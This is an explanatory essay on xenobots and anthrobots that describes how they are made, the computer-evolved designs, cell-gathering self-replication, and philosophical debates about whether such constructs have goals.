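# Xenobots, anthrobots and goals in organisms without a selection history

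## The constructs and the puzzle about their goals

Xenobots and anthrobots are small living bodies that researchers make from ordinary animal cells. Xenobots are made from embryonic cells of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and anthrobots are made from cells that line the adult human airway. Both move through water under their own power and can heal, and no frog or human ancestor ever had a body like theirs. Their behaviour sometimes looks purposeful. Biologists usually explain purpose in living things by natural selection, but selection never acted on bodies like these, so it is unclear whether they have goals and, if they do, where those goals come from.

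Even the makers of these constructs disagree about what to call them. Douglas Blackiston, a biologist who helped build the first ones, prefers "biological robots" and does not count them as organisms, as he explains in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), an essay written with his co-inventors. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on theories of agency, warns against calling them simply organisms, robots or agents, and suggests "neomachines". The word "construct" is neutral about which of these they are.

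### Cells, bodies and lifespans

A fertilised frog egg divides into a hollow ball of cells, the blastula, whose cells are pluripotent, meaning they can still become many kinds of tissue. If a researcher cuts out the upper part of the ball, the animal cap, and leaves it alone in a dish, it turns into skin. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe how the cut tissue curls into a bowl and closes into a sphere within about half an hour. By the third day the sphere has grown cilia, beating hairs on the cell surface, and starts to move around the dish. It contains the four cell types of tadpole skin: cells with many cilia, cells that secrete mucus, cells that regulate salts, and small secretory cells whose serotonin probably makes the cilia beat faster.

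Cilia are about 200 nanometres thick and 1 to 10 micrometres long, according to *AggreBots*, a paper on related cilia-driven constructs. Their beating pushes fluid across the surface of fixed tissue, but it moves a small, free-floating body through the fluid.

That sphere is the simplest xenobot. The earliest ones were more elaborate and moved using muscle. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, combined future skin cells with future heart-muscle cells and carved the tissue with forceps and a fine hot wire so that the contracting muscle pushed the body along the floor of the dish. These xenobots had no nervous system. A xenobot is typically less than a millimetre across and does not eat. It lives on the yolk that every early frog cell carries. Fotowat and colleagues report that the yolk lasts about nine or ten days, while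 Kriegman and colleagues give "days or weeks".

Anthrobots grow without being carved. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for growing each one from a single adult airway cell. For two weeks the cell multiplies inside a gel and forms a hollow ball with its cilia facing inwards, where they cannot propel it. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the ball into a thin liquid in a non-stick dish. Within about a week the tissue reorganises so that the cilia face outwards, and many of the balls begin to swim. Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 micrometres across and live for 45 to 60 days.

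In both cases the cells have a wild-type genome, the ordinary unedited genome of the species. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, a paper on living things as machines, notes that the same frog genome can yield a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. Researchers can still alter wild-type cells in other ways. For the muscle-driven xenobots, Kriegman and colleagues injected embryos with a messenger RNA that stopped cilia from forming, so that muscle alone would account for the movement. Such an injection temporarily changes what a cell makes without changing its DNA.

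Most of this work comes from one group of collaborators. Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard, computer scientists then both at the University of Vermont, and Blackiston and Michael Levin, biologists at Tufts University, published the first xenobots in January 2020. The name combines *Xenopus* and "robot". Later xenobots used cilia instead of muscle to move, and in November 2021 *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) announced xenobots that gather loose cells into new xenobots. Levin's group followed with anthrobots in 2023 and, in February 2026, with neurobots, which are xenobots containing implanted nerve cells. The newest xenobot study, *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026), uses 155 archived recordings to work out how an electrical pulse affects xenobots' movement.

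### Moving, correcting and having an end

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an end state and corrects for disturbances on the way. The idea owes much to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, which explained purpose in both animals and machines as "purpose controlled by feed-back" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, 1996). A system with negative feedback measures how far it is from some state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature, so if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer.

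Levin and Resnik (2026) set a similar standard in *Mind Everywhere*. For them, any degree of intelligence requires at least persistence, which means continuing towards a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which means reaching the goal from different starting points and being open to having it changed. A thermostat meets this standard, unlike a lump of granite. They add that a system has a goal wherever the tools of control theory or behavioural science let us predict and control it well. Whether a goal exists then depends partly on what works for an observer, which not everyone will accept.

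People who write about xenobots tend to conflate three claims of very different strength: that the construct moves in a regular way, that it corrects for disturbance, and that it has a goal of its own.

There is plenty of undisputed evidence that xenobots and anthrobots move in regular ways. Anthrobots swim in tight loops or straight lines, and the type of path correlates with body shape. Blackiston compares the cilia and muscle in xenobots to "wind-up toys", so predictable that his team can simulate them. Le and colleagues found that long electrical pulses stop xenobots while short ones leave them moving, sometimes faster than before. Pulse length did not affect which way a bot turned or whether a resting bot started to move. These regularities are useful to an engineer, but stopping a bot with a pulse does not show where it would otherwise have ended up, or whether it would have made up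 the lost distance.

To find out whether a construct corrects its course, an experimenter has to disturb it, not just watch it, and see whether it recovers. A xenobot sometimes heads one way and then abruptly doubles back "as though changing its mind", as Pioneer Works' *The World's First Programmable Organism* puts it, and Levin joked there about "nano free-will". Kriegman is skeptical, writing in the 2022 essay that xenobots have "no known mechanism of sensor-motor coordination". Their movement fits open-loop control, in which the motors run without any signal about the result. A bundle of such motors makes the same sudden turns when something tips it into a new position. Fotowat and colleagues found that neurobots, which contain nerve cells, move in more complex ways than ordinary xenobots, but they could not yet tie particular nerve activity to particular movements. More complex movement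 would not by itself show that neurobots correct their course.

Healing looks more promising as evidence of a goal, because a xenobot closes a cut in its body and so seems to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. Kriegman has an answer to this too, which is that the healing is consistent with a model of "blindly adhering bundles of sticky particles". Sticky particles should close a gap and perhaps round the body off, whereas a system that regulates its shape should restore that particular shape, after several kinds of damage and by more than one route. Both accounts predict that a cut will close, so a single closed wound is weak evidence for a goal.

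Even if a construct does correct deviations from an end, that does not show the end is its own. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees because the householder likes it that way. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) draw a related distinction between having a goal (teleology) and behaving as if one had a goal (teleonomy). They propose a thought experiment to identify things that might have goals, though passing it does not establish that they do. The test is whether a thing placed at random somewhere in its normal environment could keep itself going and multiply. Most organisms and many cells could, but genes and most organs could not, because they work only when put back in their exact place in a larger system.

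It is hard to say how a xenobot would do on the test. It survives in fresh water without food, so it is more independent than a liver. But it lives on a store of yolk that it cannot refill, and Blackiston calls its replication "a fragile process" that requires the investigator to adjust several conditions carefully. A deeper difficulty is deciding which environment is normal for a xenobot. Bourrat and Barron define the normal environment as the conditions that an entity typically encounters, but xenobots first existed in a dish in Massachusetts and have no earlier environment. Bourrat and Barron allow the test to use a laboratory as the environment and accept that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, but the result for a construct without a past depends heavily on that choice.

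### What hearts are for

The argument that a goal requires a history begins with the parts of ordinary bodies. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound that is useful to doctors. Yet biologists say that the heart is for pumping and do not say that it is for thumping, and a theory of function has to explain the difference.

Larry Wright gave an influential answer in the 1970s. As the encyclopedia states it, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping meets both conditions. Animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and left offspring who inherited such hearts, so hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and they still pump it. The thump meets only the second condition, since hearts produce it but no animal has a heart because its ancestors' hearts were audible. *The Five Marks of the Mental* gives the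 same account of the heart and treats this appeal to past effects as what lets biologists speak of functions while assuming only ordinary causes.

Wright meant his formula to cover artefacts too. *Function and Teleology*, a survey chapter, gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water, since that is why the manufacturer put them there. The manufacturer's intention plays the same role for the wiper as selection does for the heart. In both cases, the effect helps explain why the thing exists through something that happened earlier, without the future having to act on the past.

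Ruth Garrett Millikan and Karen Neander developed the biological half into the selected-effect theory. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever its past instances did that led selection to favour the organisms that had them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the approach "backward-looking". Much of its appeal is that it explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may circulate too little blood to keep the animal alive, but its function is still to pump, because hearts were selected for pumping. Robert Cummins's rival causal-role account ignores history and counts as a function any contribution that a part makes to what the whole system can do. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that on such an account the heart's pressure waves are as much a function as its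 contraction. Cummins accepted that, on his account, the defective heart lacks the function of pumping, but critics have found this too far from the way biologists and doctors talk.

The selected-effect theory is primarily about parts and traits, whereas the question about xenobots is what whole bodies pursue. The theory can be extended to that question because behaviour is also a trait, and selection can keep it for its effects. When biologists ask what gazelles gain by stotting (leaping high in the air) near a predator, they mean what stotting did for earlier gazelles. On this extension, an animal's ends are the effects for which selection kept its behaviour. Someone could accept the theory for hearts and reject the extension. But the extended theory has an awkward consequence for anything new. The first time a body does something useful, the usefulness is an accident, like a nose holding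 up a pair of glasses, and it remains one until selection or a designer has kept the thing for that reason.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle can now be put in three claims:

1. The constructs have goals.
2. Goals come only from selection or design.
3. These bodies, as wholes, had neither.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If the constructs have goals, and goals come only from selection or a designer, then one of those must have acted on these bodies, which the last claim denies.

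Each has some support. Levin and Resnik treat the gathering of loose cells into new xenobots as a new way of reaching an old goal, reproduction, when the cells can't reproduce in the normal frog way. Levin told Pioneer Works that the constructs have new preferences and capabilities, and that these "appear out of nowhere". The restriction to selection and design comes from Wright's theory, extended from traits to goals. On the missing history, *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, a study of which genes xenobot cells switch on, describes such constructs as having no history of selection "in their current multicellular embodiment". Levin has asked, in Technology Networks' *Researchers Create Cell “Neurobots” With Functional Nervous Systems*, where the properties of living forms come from if the forms "have no history of selection for those traits".

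The phrase about the current embodiment matters because the free-swimming ball has no selection history, although the frog skin cells that form it have a very long one. The words "or design" also need care, because the muscle-driven walkers of 2020 got their shapes from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores candidate designs, deletes weak ones and copies strong ones with random changes. Kriegman and colleagues had set it to favour distance travelled, so it would be odd to say that nobody designed those bodies to move. The walkers also swept loose particles into piles, which the algorithm had not been scoring when it produced them. For this reason, *ELM-CLAIM*, a set of guidelines for describing engineered living materials, separates designed, selected and emergent behaviour and holds that each supports a different kind of claim. The puzzle is hardest for emergent behaviour and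 for bodies, such as anthrobots, that take shape without a blueprint.

Five views of the constructs differ over which claim has to give way:

- The sceptical view rejects the claim that the constructs have goals, and puts their movement and healing down to beating cilia and sticky cells.
- A view that looks to the cells qualifies the claim about missing history: selection never shaped these bodies, but it did shape the cells, which bring old abilities into a new setting.
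- A view that looks to the makers rejects the claim about missing history for at least some constructs, because experimenters and an evolutionary algorithm chose their shapes for what they would do.
- The organisational account rejects the restriction to selection and design, and finds the source of a system's ends in the way its parts maintain one another now.
- Levin's own proposal rejects the same restriction on other grounds: bodies can express forms and behaviours from a non-physical "latent space" of patterns.

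A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone might be a sceptic about how xenobots swim and still trace their healing to what frog skin has always done.

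## Xenobots: designed walkers and self-assembled swimmers

How plausible each of these views looks depends partly on how a xenobot got its shape. A computer searched for the shape of the muscle-driven walkers of 2020, and a biologist carved it. The cilia-driven swimmers of 2021 took shape with very little help. Results from one kind often don't hold for the other, though it is easy to cite them as if they did.

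### Searching for a body that moves

Kriegman and colleagues gave their program a task and two kinds of simulated cube to build with. Passive cubes stood for skin, and contractile cubes, which swelled and shrank in a steady rhythm, stood for heart muscle. The program could put either kind of cube, or nothing, at each point of a grid eight cubes long, eight wide and seven high. Three options at each of 448 points give 3⁴⁴⁸ possible arrangements, or about 5.6 × 10²¹³ according to Kriegman's doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* (2020), though some of these are the same body shifted to one side.

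The task was to travel. The program let each simulated body settle for one second, noted the position of its centre of mass, and noted it again ten seconds later. The score was the straight-line distance between the two points:

distance = √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

Here (x₀, y₀) is the starting position on the ground and (x, y) is the final one. A body that moved quickly in a circle back to its starting point scored zero.

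Each run began with 50 random bodies. In every generation the program made an altered copy of each one, added one new random body, and cut the resulting 101 back to 50. It favoured bodies that travelled far, but also young lineages and bodies with less muscle. Favouring young lineages kept older, better-tuned designs from immediately eliminating every newcomer. Favouring less muscle left room for other kinds of cell that later xenobots might need. A run lasted 1,000 generations and took 18 to 22 hours of computing. The team did 100 runs from different random starts and kept the best body from each.

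Each alteration changed a small network of mathematical functions that stood in for the body's genes. The network took the position of a point in the grid and returned whether there was a cube there and which kind, so one change could alter the pattern across the whole body. Networks of this sort tend to produce regular shapes, which help with walking.

Kriegman tested the search on grids small enough that he could work out the best possible body, the largest measuring 3 × 3 × 2 cubes. The evolutionary algorithm found the best body for all five contraction patterns he tried. A rival method, which estimates the direction in which a design would improve and moves it that way, often got stuck on a worse body. Nobody knows how close the winning designs in the full grid came to the best possible one.

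### Why the first designs failed in the dish

The first attempt simulated dry land with ordinary gravity, and the program could adjust both where each cube was placed and when it contracted. The winning designs consisted entirely of muscle and bounded along, with no part of them touching the ground for an average of 47 per cent of the gait cycle.

Real constructs can't bound because they are heavier than the water around them and always keep part of their underside on the dish. The team also didn't know how heart cells would time their beats in an unfamiliar arrangement, so a design that relied on precise timing was unlikely to work.

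The team therefore changed the simulation to put the bodies under water, with weaker gravity and added drag, and slowed the beat from five per second to two, closer to the real heart tissue's rate of about one per second. They also randomized when each cube contracted and stopped the program from tuning this timing. A body could then travel far only if its shape turned uncoordinated pushes into movement in one direction. The winners of this second round touched the ground for 93.3 per cent of the test, compared with 52.7 per cent for the winners of the first.

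So the search worked on the body's shape and the placement of its muscle, and gave it no way to sense its position or adjust its course. The third view bears on whether selection inside a computer can give a living body a goal. If it can, the goal must be in the body's anatomy, because that is all the search could shape.

### Two filters and a hot wire

Before building anything, the team put the 100 winning designs through two filters. For the robustness filter, they made 20 copies of each design, scrambled the timing of the contractions in every copy, and ranked the designs by how well they still travelled. Earlier robotics work had found that designs that tolerate noise in simulation are more likely to work in the physical world.

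The build filter then removed designs that a biologist could not make by stacking layers of tissue, and designs that left too little room for later additions. Each of the outermost layers had to be a single tissue. More than half of the body had to be passive, partly because muscle uses a lot of energy and shortens the construct's life. The design could not contain narrow gaps, because living tissue closes them.

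To make the walkers for the movement tests, the team injected frog embryos at the four-cell stage with the messenger RNA that stops cilia from forming. A day later they cut out the animal caps. They laid future heart tissue from older embryos between two of these caps, gave the three layers an hour to heal together, and then sculpted the tissue with forceps and the hot wire. A finished walker had about 5,000 cells. The team could also build more exactly by separating the cells completely and placing each type where the design required, but stacking whole layers let them make roughly ten times as many constructs in the same time. Kriegman and colleagues concede in their abstract that some steps "still require manual intervention", which here included microsurgery on something less than a millimetre wide.

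The constructs were rough copies of the designs. Kriegman compared images of a colour-labelled construct with the simulated body and measured the greatest distance from any point of tissue in one to the nearest tissue of the same type in the other. This distance averaged 323 micrometres, or 38 per cent of the construct's largest diameter. A single misplaced patch can raise the figure, so it can exaggerate the overall mismatch. But the team had assembled the measured tissue by the more exact method, so the walkers in the movement tests may have matched the design less well.

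The team suppressed the cilia because of its early trials. It had made plain spheres of frog skin with no muscle and left the cilia in place, and all of them moved, in unpredictable directions and at unpredictable speeds. Designed walkers with cilia would probably have moved too, even if the design was bad, and the team could have counted that as a success. Swimming was also hard to simulate. The same trials had already shown that embryonic frog skin will move around a dish without anyone designing it to.

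### The walkers upright and upside down

The walkers' heart cells pulse at a regular rate, and Blackiston told Popular Science that this produces "sort of an inchworm type of movement" (*Meet xenobots, tiny machines made out of living parts*).

The team tested one design, the most robust of those that were also stable and energy-efficient. They simulated it 25 times, for a minute each time, with different contraction timings. They then built six constructs to the same design and filmed them in ten-minute runs. Each construct had four or five usable runs the right way up, 27 in all. They also tested each one upside down. Four of the constructs had five runs each, but the other two barely moved when inverted and got only one run each, for a total of 22.

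To test direction, Kriegman divided the possible headings into forward, backward, left and right, and counted only forward as a success. Repeated runs of the same construct are not independent, so he treated the 27 runs as six trials, one per construct. All six constructs went forward, but one hardly moved, so he did not count it as a success. If all four directions were equally likely, the chance of at least five out of six constructs going forward would be 19 in 4,096, or about 0.0046. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though counting a quarter of the circle as forward is a lenient criterion.

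Turning the constructs over reduced how far they travelled, as it did in the simulation. For the living constructs, the reported probability of such a result by chance is below 0.0001, which looks too low. Kriegman paired each upright run with an inverted one, which treats repeated runs of the same body as independent. For the two constructs with only one inverted run, he reused that run. With one pair for each of the six constructs, the same one-sided test could not have given a probability below 1 in 64. The effect is easy to see without the statistics, since only one of the six travelled far upside down. Kriegman suspects that its heart tissue lay closer to the upper surface than in the others.

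The experiment shows that the body's shape and the position of its muscle determine whether it walks and in which direction. None of the statistical comparisons tested whether the living walkers went as far as the simulation predicted, and the data cover only one design.

The inversion result also has some bearing on goals, because goal-directed behaviour is supposed to correct disturbances such as being turned over. University of Vermont's *Team Builds First Living Robots* says the overturned constructs failed "like beetles flipped on their backs". But a beetle in that position waves its legs and often gets back on its feet, while most of the inverted walkers stayed more or less where they were. This is only weak evidence against their having a goal, because a body with that shape may have no means of righting itself, but it doesn't support the idea that they were trying to get anywhere.

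### Living results and simulated ones

The 2020 work reports a range of behaviours, and accounts of it can easily blur which ones happened in living tissue:

| Behaviour | In simulation | In living constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in the predicted direction | Yes | Yes, for one design |
| Gathering loose particles | Yes | Yes |
| Colliding, circling each other and separating | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing a particular object | Yes | No |
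| Carrying an object in a pouch | Yes | No |
| Throwing an object | Yes | No |
| Closing a cut | Not simulated | Yes |

The most interesting result from the living constructs is that they gathered particles, because the team had not selected for this behaviour. The team let fine grains of carmine, a red dye, settle on the floor of a dish and put 10 to 15 constructs in the middle. Over 24 hours the constructs swept the grains into piles. The dye did not clump in a control dish without constructs. The University of Vermont describes the xenobots moving in circles and pushing pellets towards a central place, "spontaneously and collectively".

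The living constructs might be cooperating, or doing something else beyond bumping into particles, but the piles by themselves are not evidence of it. Five of the fastest simulated walkers also made piles when the team put them among a grid of loose particles, and they had no senses and no way of communicating. They were blocks of cubes that contracted with random timing. Bodies that keep moving and bumping into things will leave some of those things in heaps.

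The designed xenobots carried objects only in simulation. Some of the bodies that the program had selected for distance had a hole through the middle, which reduced drag. The team noticed that the hole could also hold cargo, a use for which the search had not selected it (biologists call such reuse exaptation). They then ran a new search that scored bodies on how far they could carry an object. They also built a body with a hole from living tissue, but without heart muscle, so it could not move cargo.

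The first scoring rule for this task rewarded bodies for moving the object a long way and ended the trial if the object pressed into the simulated floor. The floor condition was supposed to guarantee that the body was carrying the object. But in simulated water, a light object can rest on the floor without pressing into it, so the search produced bodies that scored well by pushing or dragging the object along the bottom. The team fixed this by requiring the object to sit inside a pouch.

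Pushing and throwing were also only simulated. Some bodies evolved for pushing had a notch in one corner that held the object in place. Limbs evolved in three of the five throwing runs, but every thrower was solid muscle and failed the build filter. These results show what the search can invent but are not evidence about what frog cells do.

The heart cells in the living walkers synchronized their contractions, which helped the walkers move and gave them an advantage over their simulated counterparts, whose cells contracted at random times relative to one another. Nobody had designed this coordination, and the search had not scored designs on it. Heart cells ordinarily synchronize, so this is a fair example for those who think a construct's abilities come from its cells.

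### Wounds, notches and spheres

Kriegman and colleagues emphasize that the walkers can close cuts. They argue that a metal or plastic machine would not repair itself unless somebody had selected for repair during design. They add that the walkers keep the shape the team imposed on them.

In work on the build filter, the team cut smaller and smaller notches into constructs to find out how fine a shape they could carve. Notches at least 100 micrometres wide, about 12 per cent of the body's length, lasted for the construct's lifetime. Narrower ones closed because the tissue contracts and its cells stick to any neighbours they touch.

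So the tissue closed small gaps even where the gap was part of the design. This fits Kriegman's sticky-particle account of healing, since a body restoring its designed shape would have left the notch open. But the wide notches lasted, so the constructs don't simply relax into balls. A sharper experiment would be to carve a wide notch, let the tissue settle, damage the notch, and see whether it comes back. If smooth tissue filled the notch instead, that would favour the sticky-particle account, while a rebuilt notch would be hard to explain without some kind of regulation.

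The 2021 swimmers also heal, but they are a poor subject for this question because they are roughly spherical, and a clump of sticky cells would form a sphere anyway.

### Swimmers that nobody carved

In *Applications and ethics of computer-designed organisms*, Levin, Bongard and Lunshof (2020) wrote that the walkers were difficult to make in quantity and lived less than 14 days. In March 2021, Blackiston and his collaborators described a simpler kind of xenobot in *Science Robotics*. They left out the heart muscle and most of the carving, and let the cilia grow.

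The method is little more than leaving an animal cap alone for about five days while it turns into a ciliated ball. Cells that are separated and then put back together form the same kind of ball, so the result does not depend on their original arrangement. The balls are between a quarter and half a millimetre across, somewhat smaller than the walkers, and they usually swim in a helix. They tolerate fresh and brackish water and temperatures from 4 to 26 °C. They last 10 to 14 days on their own yolk, but survive for months in a sugar-rich medium.

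The team put the swimmers through mazes and through tubes 0.6 millimetres wide, barely wider than the largest of them. A ball that swims constantly and slides along whatever wall it meets will also get through a narrow tube, and given time it may get through a maze, without the sensing and memory that animals usually use to do so. An experimenter could test for navigation by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the swimmer finds another one faster than a blindly moving ball would. Without such a comparison, the maze results show that the swimmers can move in confined spaces, which matters to an engineer, but provide little evidence about goals.

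In the published work, the researchers also gave the swimmers a memory, in the limited sense of a record that the researchers can read. They introduced an RNA that made the cells produce a fluorescent protein, which glows green under a microscope until blue light strikes it and red permanently afterwards. A swimmer that has passed through a patch of blue light therefore carries a lasting record of having been there. The colour change does not by itself alter how the cilia beat, so the swimmer does not behave differently as a result of the exposure.

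Swarms of swimmers gather particles, as the walkers did. This time the team used simulation to study a behaviour that already existed. They modelled hundreds of thousands of swarms to find out how simple the control of each body could be while still producing piles, and to look for ways to improve the piling. According to the website of IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, the task was to make piles of a certain size. Piling had been a side effect in 2020 and became a design goal a year later, so the claim that "xenobots gather debris spontaneously" is ambiguous unless the experiment is specified.

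The swimmers also made an old objection harder to avoid. Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines* introduced them as "creatures unlike anything else on Earth". Developmental biologists on social media recognised them as animal caps, which they have long cut out of frog embryos and kept in dishes, and considered them neither robots nor engineered. In his part of the 2022 essay by Blackiston and colleagues, Blackiston replied that this position "has merit" but is a narrow view that leaves out the variety of machines the design pipeline has produced.

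He is right about the walkers. An animal cap left in a dish does not acquire a core of heart muscle or a shape chosen from 100 computer searches. The critics have the better case on the swimmers, because the team made the basic body in very nearly the same way that biologists had always made animal caps. The novelty therefore lies mainly in what the researchers looked for, which was how the balls behaved in mazes, in swarms and among loose particles. The swimming is still real, and the similarity to animal caps does not explain it. Later in 2021 the researchers replaced the particles with loose frog cells, and within a few days some of the piles were swimming too.

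## Xenobots that gather cells into new xenobots

The idea of a machine that copies itself from loose parts is much older than xenobots. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that would pick parts out of a sea of spares and join them into a copy of itself. Ellery (2020), in *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, applies the idea to a machine that would copy itself on the Moon from local materials. This is called kinematic replication because the machine moves and joins parts from its surroundings instead of growing or dividing.

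Von Neumann's scheme needs a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint that describes all three. The constructor follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and then the copier duplicates the blueprint, errors included, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine. A change in the blueprint therefore appears in the new machine and all its descendants. This mattered to von Neumann because, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), he saw self-replication as a step towards artificial systems that evolve.

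In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose got a similar effect from interlocking wooden blocks. When he shook loose blocks in a tray, they stayed separate until he added a linked pair. Other blocks then knocked against the pair and linked up in the same arrangement. The blocks could link in two ways, and each kind of pair produced only more of its own kind. The shapes of the blocks took the place of a separate blueprint, and Penrose supplied the movement.

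The xenobot experiment is closer to Penrose's tray than to von Neumann's machine, except that the xenobots do the shaking.

### Twelve swimmers among 60,000 cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, started with the spherical swimmers, each with about 3,000 cells. To get loose cells from the same kind of tissue, they cut the animal caps from 30 embryos, each a day old, and soaked them in a solution without the calcium that holds cells together. They then threw away the pigmented outer layer and gently stirred the rest apart.

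They spread about 60,000 of these cells over the floor of a dish six centimetres wide, enough to make 20 more bodies the size of the parents. Then they put 12 swimmers in the middle and left the dish alone for 20 hours. They kept the lamp off because its heat caused currents in the liquid that could have moved the cells.

The swimmers pushed the cells into piles, as they had done earlier with inert particles, but the cells, unlike the particles, stuck together. A pile of at least 50 cells could pull itself into a ball, grow cilia and begin to swim about five days later. The smallest successful offspring thus had about one-sixtieth as many cells as its parents. The team moved the offspring to a clean dish to mature. If enough of them could swim, the team put the 12 largest among fresh loose cells for the next round. Each round took about a week.

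To check that the parents were responsible, the team also watched loose cells in a dish with no swimmers. These produced no offspring at any density tested, so cells that only settle and drift do not form new xenobots. The control doesn't show that the parents contribute anything beyond movement. The team could have tested that by comparing them with plastic beads of the same size, driven around the dish by a magnet. The beads would probably make some piles, since simulated bodies without senses also do. The number of offspring cannot show whether the living swimmers have pile-making as a goal.

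### Why spherical parents soon stop

The team ran five trials with spherical parents. Four produced one generation of offspring and the fifth produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation, until the piles of cells were too small to become swimmers.

A plausible explanation is that small swimmers push fewer cells, build smaller piles and so have even smaller offspring. Tripling the density of loose cells from 50 to 150 per square millimetre did not make the offspring appreciably larger. The only trial that reached a second generation had the highest density, but one trial is weak evidence that density made the difference.

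Levin has suggested feeding the xenobots as another remedy. He told Pioneer Works, for *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, that they might then make piles "in perpetuity", though he also said that nobody knows. Food would let each parent live longer, but starvation did not end the trials. The team used parents in the middle of their lives, and every new generation came from fresh cells with their own yolk. To stop the decline in size, feeding would have to make the parents push harder or give them time to build larger piles.

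Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) described xenobots as "naturally inclined to replicate", which is hard to reconcile with the results. Blackiston told IEEE EMBS that the starting conditions were "artificially set by us", and Kriegman said in Brown's press release that it is "very hard, actually, to get the system to keep reproducing".

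### How the search arrived at a C

Each round took a week, so testing many kinds of parent in the dish would have taken years. The team instead used an evolutionary algorithm similar to the one that had designed the walkers, but one that scored replication rather than distance travelled. The algorithm could change only the shape of the first parents.

Each run began with 16 random shapes. The program made nine bodies of each shape and released them among 1,262 simulated loose cells. After three simulated seconds it removed the parents and any piles that were too small. It let the remaining piles contract into balls, gave them randomly directed cilia, refilled the dish with loose cells and started again. When no pile was large enough, it gave the original shape a score:

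f = s/p + g

Here g is the number of generations of offspring, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile had to reach to become a swimmer. A swarm scored 1.5 if it produced one generation of offspring and the largest pile that generation built was half the required size. The fraction is important early in the search because most random shapes produced no offspring, and without it a near miss would have scored the same as a complete failure.

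The program then altered and culled the shapes much as the earlier search had. Each run took 48 hours on eight graphics processors, and the team did 49 runs.

The threshold for counting a pile as offspring was much higher in the simulation than in the dish. A simulated pile had to be at least two-thirds the size of a spherical parent, whereas 50 cells were enough in the dish. The team deliberately set the simulated threshold high to allow for errors elsewhere in the model. A shape therefore scored well only if it built large piles, which the real spheres had failed to keep producing.

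One successful lineage started from a sphere whose best pile reached 74 per cent of the threshold. Some of its descendants were flexible rings, and in a swarm of nine, two rings together built one pile that was large enough. Later the ring opened into a C. A swarm of these built three large piles, and one of the resulting offspring built another. Blackiston and Kriegman explain in captions to their simulation videos that a ring does better than a sphere because it bends around the cells "like a shovel". H-shaped bodies did better still. C-shaped bodies, which had a single mouth that caught loose cells and held them together as the body moved, did best. Kriegman called the result "very non-intuitive" in the press release and wondered why the best design had one small mouth and not five.

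The C was also a shape Blackiston could make. The team pressed young spheres flat for three hours so they would not roll over, let them grow for another day, and then carved the C. After an hour of healing, the construct kept this shape for the rest of its life.

### What the new shape added

The team managed three trials with C-shaped parents:

| First parents | Loose cells per square millimetre | Generations of offspring in each trial |
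|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 25 to 150 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C-shaped | 61, 61 and 91 | 2, 3, 4 |

The C-shaped trial with only two generations ended early because a fungal infection stopped the xenobots from moving. The new shape therefore raised the maximum from two generations to four, and the average from 1.2 to 3. (Pioneer Works gives three and five as the maximums, which would be right if the first parents counted as a generation.)

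Kriegman and colleagues put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.019. This figure seems to come from an approximation that is rough for only eight trials. Three of the eight results can be assigned to the C-shaped parents in 56 ways, and two of these favour the C as strongly as the real outcome, so the exact probability is about 0.036. The C shape probably does help, especially as the spheres had the advantage of the densest dish, but three trials with it are too few to tell how much.

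The first offspring of C-shaped parents were also larger. The paper reports that their diameter, adjusted for the density of loose cells, "increased 149%". But it also calls the change from 1.2 generations to 3 an increase of 250 per cent, when 3 is 250 per cent of 1.2 and the increase is 150 per cent. If the team calculated both figures in the same way, the offspring were about one and a half times as wide, an increase of about half.

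Those offspring were spheres, so the C-shaped parents built only the first generation and spheres built the rest. Their lines lasted more generations because the decline started from a larger size. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring closely tracked the number of generations that followed, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Much of this correlation may come from the difference between the two kinds of parent, since the C-shaped ones had both larger offspring and longer runs.

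### Circuits that only simulated xenobots repaired

The study also includes a forecast, made entirely in simulation, of what self-replicating xenobots could be used for. The team put simulated C-shaped bodies in a dish with tiny batteries, lights and sticky wires. As the bodies moved at random, they sometimes pushed a wire into place and switched on a light. They also piled up loose cells, which became new bodies that moved more wires.

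After a fixed time, the program discarded the first parents and split their offspring between two new dishes, each with another unfinished circuit. After 50 rounds of splitting, the swarms had switched on 5,024 lights. The total grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Growth at that rate eventually overtakes any fixed number of robots working at a steady rate, but it is slower than the "exponential utility" in the paper's section heading.

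The forecast assumes that someone supplies loose cells at an increasing rate. Kriegman and colleagues think this is feasible because one female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day. They also used simulation to find arrangements of walls that helped spheres replicate, and body shapes that could replicate in a cluttered dish where spheres got stuck. These results are simulated, so they don't show what living xenobots can do.

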